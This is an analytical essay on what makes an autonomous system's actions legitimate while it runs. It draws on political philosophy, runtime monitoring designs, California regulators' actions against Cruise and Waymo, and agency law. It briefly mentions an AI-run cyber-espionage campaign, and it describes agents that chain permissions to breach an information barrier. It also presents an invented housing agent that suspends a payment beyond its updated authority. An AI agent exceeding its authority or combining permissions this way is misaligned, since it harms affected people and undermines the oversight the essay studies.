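# Runtime legitimacy: what makes an autonomous system's actions legitimate while it is operating

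## What legitimacy means, and what it means to ask about it during operation

Power is legitimate when someone holds or uses it rightfully. Political philosophers developed this idea mainly for states, which tax, fine and imprison people, and claim a right to do this that a protection racket lacks. But employers, banks, housing offices and anyone else who can decide matters for other people, whether or not those people agree, can also be asked what gives them the right.

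An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Companies and public bodies have begun to let such systems approve requests, make payments and restrict accounts. Usually somebody approves the system once, and it then acts many times in conditions the approver never saw. The question of runtime legitimacy is whether a particular action, at the time the system takes it, is a rightful exercise of power over those it affects. "Runtime" is the software term for the period in which a program is running. An action may comply with the system's rules, and even produce the right result, without being legitimate.

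### Rightful power, and power that people believe to be rightful

People use the word "legitimate" in two senses that are often confused. A power has normative legitimacy if it meets the moral conditions for being rightful, whatever anyone thinks of it. It has perceived legitimacy, which social scientists also call descriptive or sociological legitimacy, if the people subject to it believe it is rightful. Surveys can measure this belief but cannot, by themselves, show that it is true.

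The belief account goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief that lends prestige to the people in charge. He named three main sources of this belief: the order's age, faith in its rulers, and trust in its legality. Weber wanted to explain why some social orders last, and he thought that faith in an order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. He left morality out because that explanation doesn't depend on whether the faith is deserved.

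The political theorist David Beetham disagreed with Weber about how belief makes power legitimate. The encyclopedia quotes him as saying that power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. Suppose the residents of a town believe that officials must give reasons for their decisions, and consider a secretive licensing office legitimate because they wrongly think it does so. The office is legitimate on Weber's account because the residents believe it is, but not on Beetham's, because it does not meet their own standard.

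Writers on AI do not always separate the moral conditions for legitimacy from public belief in it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites Beetham for a definition of legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, but this sounds closer to Weber's view, which Beetham was correcting. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) finds that much of the literature on automated decisions slips from moral conditions to public belief. It objects that someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice, which a favourable opinion poll would not refute.

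Stone and Mittelstadt also give reasons to expect public belief to be a poor guide to legitimacy. People stop re-examining an institution once it has become part of daily life, automation gives an impression of objectivity, and firms often keep the workings of their systems secret. They still think belief is worth studying, because operators depend on public support and campaigners can use its loss to force change. That seems right, as long as the belief that a system is legitimate isn't taken as proof that it is.

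The moral conditions for legitimacy have long been disputed, with proposals including consent, better results and democratic authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt give a useful minimum that doesn't depend on settling that dispute. Legitimacy concerns the relation between those who can unilaterally make decisions affecting others' interests and those whose interests are affected. An affected party, in this sense, is anyone whose interests an action affects, including people who never use the system.

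### Legality, correctness, safety, trust and fairness

Legitimacy is easily confused with other good qualities of a decision, perhaps most easily with legality, which is conformity with the law in force. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2022), in *Legality, Legitimacy, and Instrumental Possibility in Human and Computational Governance*, describe legality as running from the top down, from a given source of law, and legitimacy as running from the bottom up, from the people who perform an act or are subjected to it. Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate the difference with apartheid South Africa, which had laws against murder. Preventing murder was reason enough to let the state enforce those laws, even though the regime had no right to rule. An arrest for murder could therefore be lawful, and justified on balance, and still be open to the objection that the regime had no right to make it.

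An action can be correct without being legitimate. Suppose you invest brilliantly, care about your friend, and would manage your friend's money far better than your friend does. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that none of this entitles you to take over the bank account. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, connects this point to what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better automatically makes someone the boss. Some philosophers do ground authority in better results, so the fallacy is open to dispute, but even they need an argument for why better results confer authority.

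The confusion of legitimacy with safety often starts with a system's developers. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, discusses image generators that refuse certain requests, such as a picture with a celebrity's face. The companies describe these refusals as a way of making their models safe and aligning them with human values. Lazar accepts that this is partly true, but adds that the companies are using the model to govern its users. Even if a refusal prevents real harm, it might not explain why this company gets to make the rule for millions of people. The engineering paper *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) similarly argues that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model, while authority depends on where and how an organisation deploys it. One bank may let a model move customers' money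 while another lets the same model only read balances.

Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron were all seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt use them to show how far public belief can differ from the facts. The same examples show that trust can be misplaced, since it is an attitude of the person who trusts. An office also doesn't lose a right it really has because the public is suspicious of it.

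Researchers on automated decisions have focused mostly on fairness. Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. There are competing statistical definitions of fairness for such scores, and Lazar notes that the chief executive's choice of one over another affects thousands of cases. Even if Northpointe chose the best definition and applied it perfectly, a defendant could still ask why a company's executive has any say over bail. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that this question comes first, and that going straight to fairness assumes the executive is entitled to that say. Conversely, a decision can be legitimate without being fair, at least outside politics. In their example, a girl may choose her birthday dinner without giving her brother's tastes any weight.

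### Who may exercise power, how, and for what ends

Lazar organizes these distinctions in an account of power, which he defines as one agent's ability to shape another's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. He argues that exercising power is open to objection even when the aims are good. It can interfere with a person's freedom. It also sets one person above another, which is hard to reconcile with social equality, and if a few people set the terms on which everyone lives, the public no longer governs itself. A good outcome might outweigh these objections without answering them. Answering them fully requires power to meet three standards.

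- **What:** people must use the power for justified ends. Lazar calls this substantive justification.
- **How:** they must use it in the right way. Like cases get like treatment, those affected can find out why a decision went as it did, they can contest it, and someone can review and remove the people in charge for persistent misconduct. Lazar calls this procedural legitimacy, and he accepts that not every use of power has to meet so exacting a list.
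- **Who:** the people using the power must be the ones with the authority to do so in that institution. Lazar calls this proper authority.

Lazar supports the third standard with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health services wanted phone apps that could work with manual contact tracing, which might have required a central database of people's contacts. But an app could work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed, and the companies chose a decentralised design that could not support manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but he finds it hard to believe that the decision was theirs to make, when democracies have public health authorities.

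Lazar uses the word "legitimacy" for the "how" question, while Stone and Mittelstadt adopt his three questions but use the word for "who". So a reader of both papers can easily think they disagree about more than they do.

It seems unwise to choose between them when judging a single action, because good procedure alone doesn't give the wrong party the right to act, and the right party can still overstep. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves allow for this. When a grant of power comes with limits on manner and purpose, an act outside those limits is *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") and so illegitimate. They add that such limits usually leave some room for honest error. It is not obvious how much room a machine should get.

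### Institutions, systems and single actions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats legitimacy as a virtue both of political institutions and of the decisions made within them. These are separate judgements, because a properly elected parliament can make a decision it has no power to make, and an illegitimate state can do something justified, as apartheid South Africa did in prohibiting murder. An autonomous system adds a layer between the institution and the decision, which is the institution's choice to hand a class of decisions to that system.

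According to Stone and Mittelstadt, that choice does not always need its own justification. A company that rightfully holds the power to hire and fire does not have to justify that power again each time it buys software. A new relation of power does need justification, and automation can create one by bringing in a new party or by changing what an existing party can do. In their account, COMPAS did both. It gave a private company influence over detention, and it let judges rely on scores that made their own decisions more opaque. Several parties may also need to justify their power over the same system, since designers, sellers and users can all make choices that affect the person subject to it.

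It is less clear whether the system itself can hold power. By Lazar's rough test, A has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules fails the last condition, so the power belongs to the people who installed it. A learning system that operates too fast and too widely for its operators to control might pass. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and credits AI with a legitimacy of its own, based on confidence in its design, apparent neutrality and demonstrated efficiency, though it calls those foundations brittle. They look more like reasons people defer to a machine, which would make this perceived legitimacy. It is usually safest to treat "the system is legitimate" as shorthand for saying that somebody is entitled to use this system on these people for this purpose.

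### Approval and operation

An approval is a decision people make, before operation, to let an organisation use the system for stated purposes and under stated conditions. Operation is the period afterwards, when the system acts in the world. The principal is the organisation or person the system acts for. An approval typically comes with delegated authority, a right to act that one party gives another, within limits and until it lapses or the giver withdraws it.

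Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, observed that traditional certification requires the software, its surroundings and all supporting evidence to be in their final form. But developers were already leaving parts of a system's configuration until it was loaded or running, and adaptive systems changed their own functions as they ran. Present-day AI agents leave even more to be decided at runtime. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes how a model picks each action from a set of tools while the agent is running and fills in the details itself. Whoever approves such an agent approves a range of possible actions without seeing most of them.

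The world can also change while a system stays the same. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe the resulting "evaluation-execution gap", in which an approval that was valid at the start may stop authorising an action once the facts, evidence, policy or underlying authority have changed. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) presents the theorem that if conditions change continuously and a system never recomputes its authority when it acts, it will eventually act on authority that is no longer valid. The proof assumes that the required conditions no longer hold at some later moment, so it makes the problem precise but doesn't show how common it is.

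*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, which is how much of an agent's whole authority the current evidence, conditions and policy still justify. In all these proposals, the principal grants authority to the system. A valid grant establishes that the principal wanted the action, but not that the principal was entitled to do it to the affected party.

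### A phrase without an agreed definition

"Runtime legitimacy" has no agreed definition, and recent authors who write about legitimacy and AI mean strikingly different things by the word.

The nearest relative of the phrase is probably "pre-action legitimacy", from Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*. Lavi starts from a set of required conditions $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each of which a proposed action $a$ either meets or fails. The rule is:

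$$\text{allow } a \iff C_i(a) = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Otherwise the system must hold off, ask for more information or pass the case to someone else. Lavi contrasts this with a scoring system, which adds up weighted signals and acts when the total reaches a threshold $\theta$.

In the worked case, a platform's software proposes to suspend an account. There are repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, suspicious past activity and a high confidence score, and together they clear the threshold. Nobody has checked the context, though, and the real cause might be a hijacked device or a coordinated campaign of false reports. The scoring system suspends the account. Lavi's rule blocks the suspension, because strength elsewhere cannot make up for one missing requirement. (The proof that scoring allows such trade-offs needs the other weights to add up to at least $\theta$. With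 a higher threshold the score behaves like a hard requirement, and Lavi counts that as no longer pure scoring.)

Lavi leaves open what the conditions should be, and mentions sufficient context, reversibility, proportionality and authority only as examples. So the definition gives legitimacy a form but no moral content. An operator who wrote down bad conditions, or too few, would get actions that count as legitimate under the definition and still wrong the people they affect.

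*AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document with no standing as a standard), uses "legitimacy" more narrowly. It separates two checks on a command. The first is whether the cryptographic signature is valid, which shows that the command is authentic and unaltered. The second, which it calls legitimacy, is whether the authority behind the command remains admissible under current policy, evidence, time and circumstances. For example, a warehouse robot holds a signed instruction to collect trolley 4 from bay 7, but sensors now place the trolley in bay 4. The signature is still valid, but the evaluator returns "denied". This is a sensible check, and the idea that authority can go out of date is important for what follows. But this use of the word is very different from its use in political philosophy, because nobody in the example has power over anybody else.

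For Abiri, by contrast, legitimacy depends on the governed public recognising the power over it as justified. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, as social media companies did. They brought people wider access and easier publishing but still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge. To assess this kind of legitimacy, one would have to look at the people governed, because inspecting the system's internal state could not reveal it.

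Wei, in *AI Autonomous Governance*, lists four conditions: transparency, auditability, the ability of people to intervene, and traceable responsibility. They apply to the whole arrangement for managing a system, before, during and after it acts. An action could therefore pass McPhillips's test but fail Lavi's, and belong to an arrangement that meets Wei's conditions but that the public detests.

### An invented example: the suspended housing payment

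A single case helps to keep these senses apart. This one is invented.

In January a local council approves an autonomous agent to help administer housing payments. When two official records about a household conflict, the agent may suspend that household's payments for up to 30 days. In March the council changes its policy to require an officer's consent before any suspension affecting a household with children, but nobody updates the agent. On 3 June the agent suspends the payment of a household with children without an officer's consent, relying on a record six weeks old. The tenant was ineligible for the payment, so the result is correct.

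Some real cases are easier to condemn. *The Digital Gorilla* reports that an automated system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as potential fraud. Its inaccuracy alone is reason to object. The invented case removes that objection so that we can see what other objections remain.

The failure in March is ordinary. Skoric and colleagues describe organisations in which front-office staff can see that a system is handling a case badly but have no power to change it, while the people who design it or write the policy never hear of the problem. In March, communication failed in the other direction. The council changed its mind, but the change never reached the software.

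The example raises at least these questions:

- Did the January approval cover what the agent did in June, in circumstances that nobody had considered in January?
- After March, did the agent still have any authority to suspend payments to households with children? And does it matter that the record was six weeks old?
- Does the tenant's ineligibility make the suspension rightful, or was the council just lucky?
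- The tenant never agreed to deal with an agent, and may have voted against every councillor who approved it. What gave the council the right to use it on this household?
- What should the tenant have been able to find out, and whom could the tenant have asked to stop the suspension before the rent fell due?
- Who has to answer for it: the councillors, the officers who forgot the update, or whoever built the agent?
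- If the tenant shrugs and accepts the decision, does that change anything? What if the neighbours are outraged?
- Which of these things could software have checked on 3 June, before the payment stopped?

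## Whether approval makes later actions legitimate

There is a short argument that the council cannot justify its suspension in June solely by pointing to its approval of the agent in January, although that is the obvious defence.

1. An approval covers a class of actions under stated conditions.
2. Operation produces actions and conditions outside that class, because the system, its surroundings or the rules change.
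3. Permission given for some conditions does not extend to others.

It follows that approval doesn't cover everything a system does in operation. This conclusion doesn't apply to actions inside the approved class, and something other than approval might justify the rest. But if it is right, having approved the system doesn't settle whether a particular action was legitimate.

### Testing the premises

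California attaches written conditions to its approval of driverless cars. A company that wants to run them there needs a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that the DMV approved new rules for these permits on 28 April 2026. Under the rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer must identify its vehicles' "operational design domain", the places, road types, weather and other conditions in which they are meant to drive. For ordinary cars, it must log at least 50,000 test miles across that domain. It must also submit a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicles are safe enough. Finally, it must certify that it has designed the vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside that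 domain.

Many approvals are vaguer. A council could resolve only that an agent may "administer housing payments". It's doubtful that this broad wording usefully covers more than a specific approval would, because an approver judges that a use of the system is acceptable, and nobody can have made that judgement about a kind of situation they never considered. Even a careful approval has limits. Fisher, Collins and colleagues stress in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. It establishes that the risk is acceptable in law, but does not guarantee that the system is safe.

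Systems change during operation, but change alone doesn't take them outside the approved class. Fisher and colleagues note that certifiers often assume a finite set of hazards, which engineers can identify beforehand and which will stay the same for the life of the system. They think many of these assumptions may be false for complex autonomous systems. Parts wear out, developers change the software, and the surroundings change. But a class drawn widely enough will cover many such changes, just as a car approved for rain is still within its approval when it rains.

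An action can also fall outside what anyone approved when nothing has changed. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ended up on top of her. Because it had detected a collision, it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023) quotes a Cruise spokesperson describing the manoeuvre as an attempt to avoid further safety issues. Pulling over is generally sensible after a crash, and California's present rules require manufacturers to describe how a failing car will get clear of the traffic lanes. But it was a terrible thing to do with a person under the car, and apparently nobody had provided for that. So the premise about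 operation should mention lack of foresight as well as change.

Approvals also tend to list actions one at a time, but the harm may come from the order in which they are taken. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe an office agent with permission to read a database and send email. An inspector would find nothing wrong with either step alone, but reading the database and then emailing someone outside the company might leak data. In a similar example at a financial institution, an advisory agent looks at confidential information about a pending deal and then hands a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Each agent keeps to its own permissions, but together they breach the barrier. The paper is conceptual and has no experimental results, but these examples show the problem without them.

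The premise that permission does not extend to other conditions is the weakest of the three as stated. Suppose a neighbour lends you a car to get to the hospital, the bridge turns out to be shut, and you take a longer route. No reasonable neighbour would say you took the car without permission. People give permission for reasons, and it usually still holds if a change doesn't affect those reasons. A better version of the premise is that permission does not extend to conditions that would have mattered to the person who gave it.

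The repaired premise still supports the conclusion, but now somebody has to judge which changes matter. In the housing case, the record was six weeks old. If the councillors knew in January that the records office sends updates every two months, they had accepted records up to two months old. If they thought the agent checked fresh records each morning, they probably hadn't. An officer who was unsure could ask. An agent that settles the question itself is deciding how far its own powers reach, and it seems odd to leave that decision to the agent when those powers are in doubt.

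### The case for inherited legitimacy

The opposing view is that a system's later actions inherit their legitimacy from its approval. If the right body properly approved the system, and the system stays within its approved limits, each of its actions is legitimate without further justification.

Many public officials hold standing powers, granted in general terms because whoever grants them can't foresee every case. A parking warden doesn't need a new mandate for each ticket, and a motorist can't object that the council never considered their particular situation. It would be strange if this power became invalid when the council gave the same job, with the same limits, to a machine.

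Specific rules also make it easier for people to plan. A tenant can plan around a rule that payments stop when two official records conflict, but no one can plan around a rule that payments stop whenever stopping them would, all things considered, be rightful. Operators need predictability too, since a company that has driven 50,000 test miles to get a permit needs some assurance that the permit will still be valid next week.

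The usual proposal for getting fresh judgement is to have a person approve each important action, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. A reviewer with a lot to read and very little time may approve requests without evaluating them.

The best argument that later actions can inherit some legitimacy from prior approval is that denying it leads to a regress. A person or another program that checks an action while the system is running does so under a power that somebody granted earlier. If earlier grants can't make later actions legitimate, they can't make the check legitimate either, and the check would need a check of its own. This seems decisive against the view that prior approval counts for nothing.

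Prior approval may not be enough, and the comparison with officials supports the inheritance view less than it seems to. A housing officer told to suspend payments when records conflict can hold off and ring a manager if they see that the conflict is a typing error. We tolerate broad standing powers partly because the people who hold them can usually tell when using them would be a mistake. Machines are often bad at this. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who thinks that driverless cars are safer than human drivers but that "many times, it can't understand context".

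A defender of inheritance therefore needs a substitute for the officer's good sense. The approval must have limits that the system can recognise. Someone has to keep checking whether the approver's assumptions still hold, and be able to narrow or suspend the approval quickly when they don't.

### Whether static compliance fails once judgement is delegated

Some writers think that no such supplement will save the old model. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) claims that static, compliance-based governance fails once people delegate judgement to systems that decide at machine speed. Static governance here means writing the rules in advance, engineering the system to comply, and holding someone accountable afterwards. Rohde argues that this worked for factories and banks because inspectors and auditors could keep up with them, which they can't do with thousands of decisions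 made in milliseconds. Rohde takes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, the principle that control gets worse as observation and response fall behind, and concludes that oversight must run continuously alongside the system. Rohde proposes a "Governance Twin", a parallel system devised with colleagues, which would watch for drift and let people step in.

Rohde is right that a correction made after ten thousand decisions comes too late for those decisions. But a rule can forbid a result without predicting every way of reaching it. Rohde's further argument, that a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an agent will decide in 2026, would apply equally to speed limits, which legislatures set without anticipating particular journeys.

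The evidence is also thin. Rohde's only practical case is an anonymised illustration that draws on Anthropic's report of an AI-run cyber-espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets and approved each escalation. Rohde concludes that they followed the rules and obtained the approvals, yet the outcome was not what anyone intended. But the people giving those approvals were running an espionage campaign, so it is hard to learn much from the case about whether a proper approval still makes a system's actions legitimate once it is operating.

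There is a narrower claim that survives. Kaptein and colleagues represent a policy as a function that estimates the probability of a violation:

$$p = \pi(\text{agent},\ \text{steps so far},\ \text{proposed step},\ \text{state of the organisation}).$$

An ordinary list of permissions is the special case in which the agent's earlier steps make no difference. More or less by definition, it can't express a rule that depends on those steps, such as "no outside email after reading confidential records". The organisation can write that rule in advance and have someone approve it, but the rule can only be applied while the agent is running. Distinguishing between writing a rule and applying it resolves much of the disagreement over static compliance. Rohde takes a similar position, calling static rules necessary but insufficient.

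### What a system can detect about its own limits

The inheritance view relies on the system staying within its limits, so it matters whether the system can detect when it exceeds them. Fisher and colleagues sketch a design that might do this. The system has a safety model, which records the limits from its certification, and a self model, which describes its parts and how each should behave. Small programs called runtime monitors compare the two models as the system operates.

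In one example, an unmanned aircraft must report its flight status to the operator at least once a second. Its health monitoring finds damage to the antenna. According to the self model, the aircraft cannot send anything without a working antenna, so a monitor can infer that the aircraft can no longer meet the requirement. The aircraft then looks for another way to send its reports, and if there isn't one it may have to make an emergency landing. It detects that it has left its certified limits, or is about to, and tries to stop matters getting worse, but it does not recertify itself.

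Other faults are harder to catch. The system can easily detect when a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, but a sensor that has lost its calibration may keep sending false readings at the right rate. Fisher and colleagues present all this as a framework for future work. They expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents that software can't easily turn into checks.

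A little notation helps to show what such checks can miss. Let $L$ be the set of situations that the approval covers, and $s$ the situation the system is really in. The system has direct access to neither. It has an estimate $\hat{s}$, from its sensors and records, and a version of the limits $\hat{L}$, which somebody wrote into it. What it can check is whether

$$\hat{s} \in \hat{L},$$

while what we care about is whether $s \in L$. The check can pass wrongly because the estimate is off or because the written limits are. The housing agent was exposed to both errors. Its record of the household was six weeks old, so $\hat{s}$ may have been out of date, and nobody had entered the March policy, so $\hat{L}$ certainly was. A program with no bugs at all would have found nothing wrong on 3 June.

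*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) gives a method for deciding what to monitor during operation. A safety case rests on predictions, some of which may turn out to be false or become false later. So before deployment, engineers go through the safety case claim by claim and ask what evidence from operation would undermine each one. They then choose something to monitor and a trigger, the point at which engineers should respond to the evidence. The paper's running example is the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. The paper doesn't sort monitors by whether a single car could detect the problem, but doing so would be useful.

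| What to monitor | Trigger | Could one car notice it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the detection software | An unapproved version is running | Yes |
| Camera calibration | More than six months since the last one | Yes |
| Camera images | They fall outside the range of the test images | Partly, for the features that engineers chose to measure |
| Missed pedestrians across the fleet | The rate per 1,000 miles is over 10% above the rate in testing | No |
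| Incident reports from operators | A report of a possibly hazardous detection failure | No |

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it doesn't register the error, so somebody has to find the misses another way and add them up over many cars. In this scheme, people also investigate a trigger, and they may conclude that the risk is still tolerable, restrict where the cars drive or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy had not yet evaluated their monitors in real operation, so the method is still a reasoned proposal.

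The same problem affects any limit that the system has to perceive. A car can check its position against a map and its speed against a number. A rule against entering active construction zones is much harder to check, because a car that fails to recognise the zone will also fail to detect that it has left its limits.

Monitors can also fail to record the reason for an action. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a car that speeds because its stored speed limit is wrong with one that speeds because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A certifier may want to treat the two differently, but a monitor that records only speed will give the same reading for both.

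### How regulators supervise approved systems

A California deployment permit has no expiry date. It lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up.

Under the California DMV rules, a company needs a new approval before it can put some changes on the road, including new areas, new types of road, different hours, a different model of car, and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. A new version of the driving software, in the same car on the same roads, isn't on the list. That looks like a sizeable gap, although the DMV can suspend a permit at once if a company deploys automated functions that it never disclosed. Even a software change meant to fix a problem may not work. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that in November 2026 the federal road safety agency opened an investigation into a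 fix that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had made to stop its cars passing stopped school buses.

California's rules deal better with changes in the law. The manufacturer must certify that it will update its software by the date any change to the traffic code takes effect. If the council had put a similar term in its contract for the housing agent, someone would have been responsible for entering the March policy in March. California also lets emergency officials close an area to driverless cars while the cars are operating. Once the manufacturer receives the officials' message, it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

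If something goes wrong, the DMV can suspend or revoke the permit, or restrict it to fewer cars, fewer roads, shorter hours or cars with a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately against an imminent hazard or a company that has misrepresented safety information. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the regulations give the DMV substantial discretion and do not define "unreasonable risk", the standard for many of these decisions. This somewhat weakens the argument from predictability, at least for operators.

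The DMV used its earlier powers against Cruise on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave grounds that included the cars being unsafe for public operation and the company having misrepresented safety information. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suspension order alleged that Cruise had at first shown investigators the crash video without the part where the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise denied withholding anything. The dispute matters for the inheritance view because a regulator relies largely on the company's own reports to know how an approved system is behaving. If those reports are false, the regulator may leave in place an approval it would otherwise have withdrawn.

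Waymo's case is more recent and in some ways more instructive, because supervision continued for months. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily stopped in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through freeway construction sites. Waymo issued a recall in June and returned to the freeways in July. The recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

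On 14 August a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

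On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding that recurring incursions into construction zones where people were working posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

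The supervision partly worked. The DMV withdrew permission for freeway driving, where things had gone wrong, and left permission for city streets in place. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by WFTV, said this was firmer than regulators had been before. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in other states, where the DMV has no power, whereas Cruise had at first said in 2023 that its operations elsewhere would continue. The August letter shows that a company can hold a three-month-old approval from one regulator when another finds part of its service hazardous. It isn't evidence that a regulator studied work zones and missed the danger, because it concerned a passenger safety plan.

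Other jurisdictions also require by law that systems be supervised while in use. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must arrange to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road, and they can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In March 2026, before the amendment, Kaptein and colleagues expected the high-risk provisions to take effect that August.

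### Where the two views still differ

The inheritance view and its rival lead to the same conclusion about most actions once the inheritance view includes limits, monitoring and a power to suspend. Under both views, an action within the limits is legitimate when the approver's assumptions hold, but the approval does not support an action that is outside the limits or taken after a suspension.

They still disagree about actions that a system takes within its limits after an assumption has failed but before anyone has withdrawn the approval. From 5 to 11 November, Waymo's permit still allowed its cars on California's freeways. If the permit alone determines legitimacy, an ordinary freeway trip was legitimate on 10 November but would not have been on 12 November. But the DMV's finding was about how the cars behaved around construction zones, and nobody has suggested that they behaved better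 on the 10th. The permit seems to have lost its justification before the DMV changed it.

The inheritance view is right that someone must have final authority over whether a permit is in force, and that this authority can't belong to every motorist. It is also right that an operator shouldn't be blamed for relying on its permit when it has seen no sign of trouble. That excuse gets weaker as the operator learns more, and operators usually learn first because the data come from their own machines. An operator that has seen one of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's triggers go off can't justify continuing just by citing its permit. The delay also matters more for software than for officials, because a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake in every car, while other wardens may not share one warden's misunderstanding of a rule.

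The housing suspension is illegitimate on either view, because from March the council's limits required an officer's consent, and they applied even though the agent didn't know about them. Without the March change, the agent would have been within its limits, acting on a record six weeks old. On the inheritance view, the suspension would then be legitimate, and a tenant who objected would have to get the rule changed. On the other view, its legitimacy would depend on whether the councillors had assumed fresher records when they gave their approval. If somebody in the housing office already knew the records were running late, the January approval would be a poor justification to give the tenant.

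## Delegated authority at the moment of acting

People often act on instructions some time after receiving them, and something may have changed in the meantime. This can happen when a shop's buyer orders stock, or when an estate agent accepts an offer for an owner who is abroad. Courts use the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to decide whether such a person still had authority. The council has much the same problem with its January approval, except that its agent is a program.

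In the United States, the usual reference on agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its summaries of the law do not bind courts, though courts often follow them. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control.

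Under section 2.01, an agent has "actual authority" if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to take it. The belief has to rest on the principal's manifestations, meaning the words or conduct by which the principal has made its wishes known. Because the test is what the agent could reasonably believe when acting, a principal who changes its mind but tells nobody has not withdrawn the agent's authority.

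### Scope, lapse, withdrawal and ratification

Under Section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal expressly or implicitly asked for, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Lawyers call the unspoken part implied authority. Someone told to buy chairs can normally arrange delivery, but can't add desks just because the office looks bare. The agent also has to interpret instructions sensibly. If the agent knows that the manager says "chairs" to mean stools, the agent has authority to buy stools. An agent also needs authority to pass the job to someone else, which matters for software agents that hand tasks to one another.

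An agent's authority ends when the parties agreed it would. Under section 3.09, it also ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer assent to the agent acting on their behalf. For example, an agent instructed to repaint a warehouse loses that authority on learning that the warehouse has burned down, even if the principal hasn't withdrawn the instruction. The principal can also withdraw authority, generally even after promising not to, but under section 3.10 the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it.

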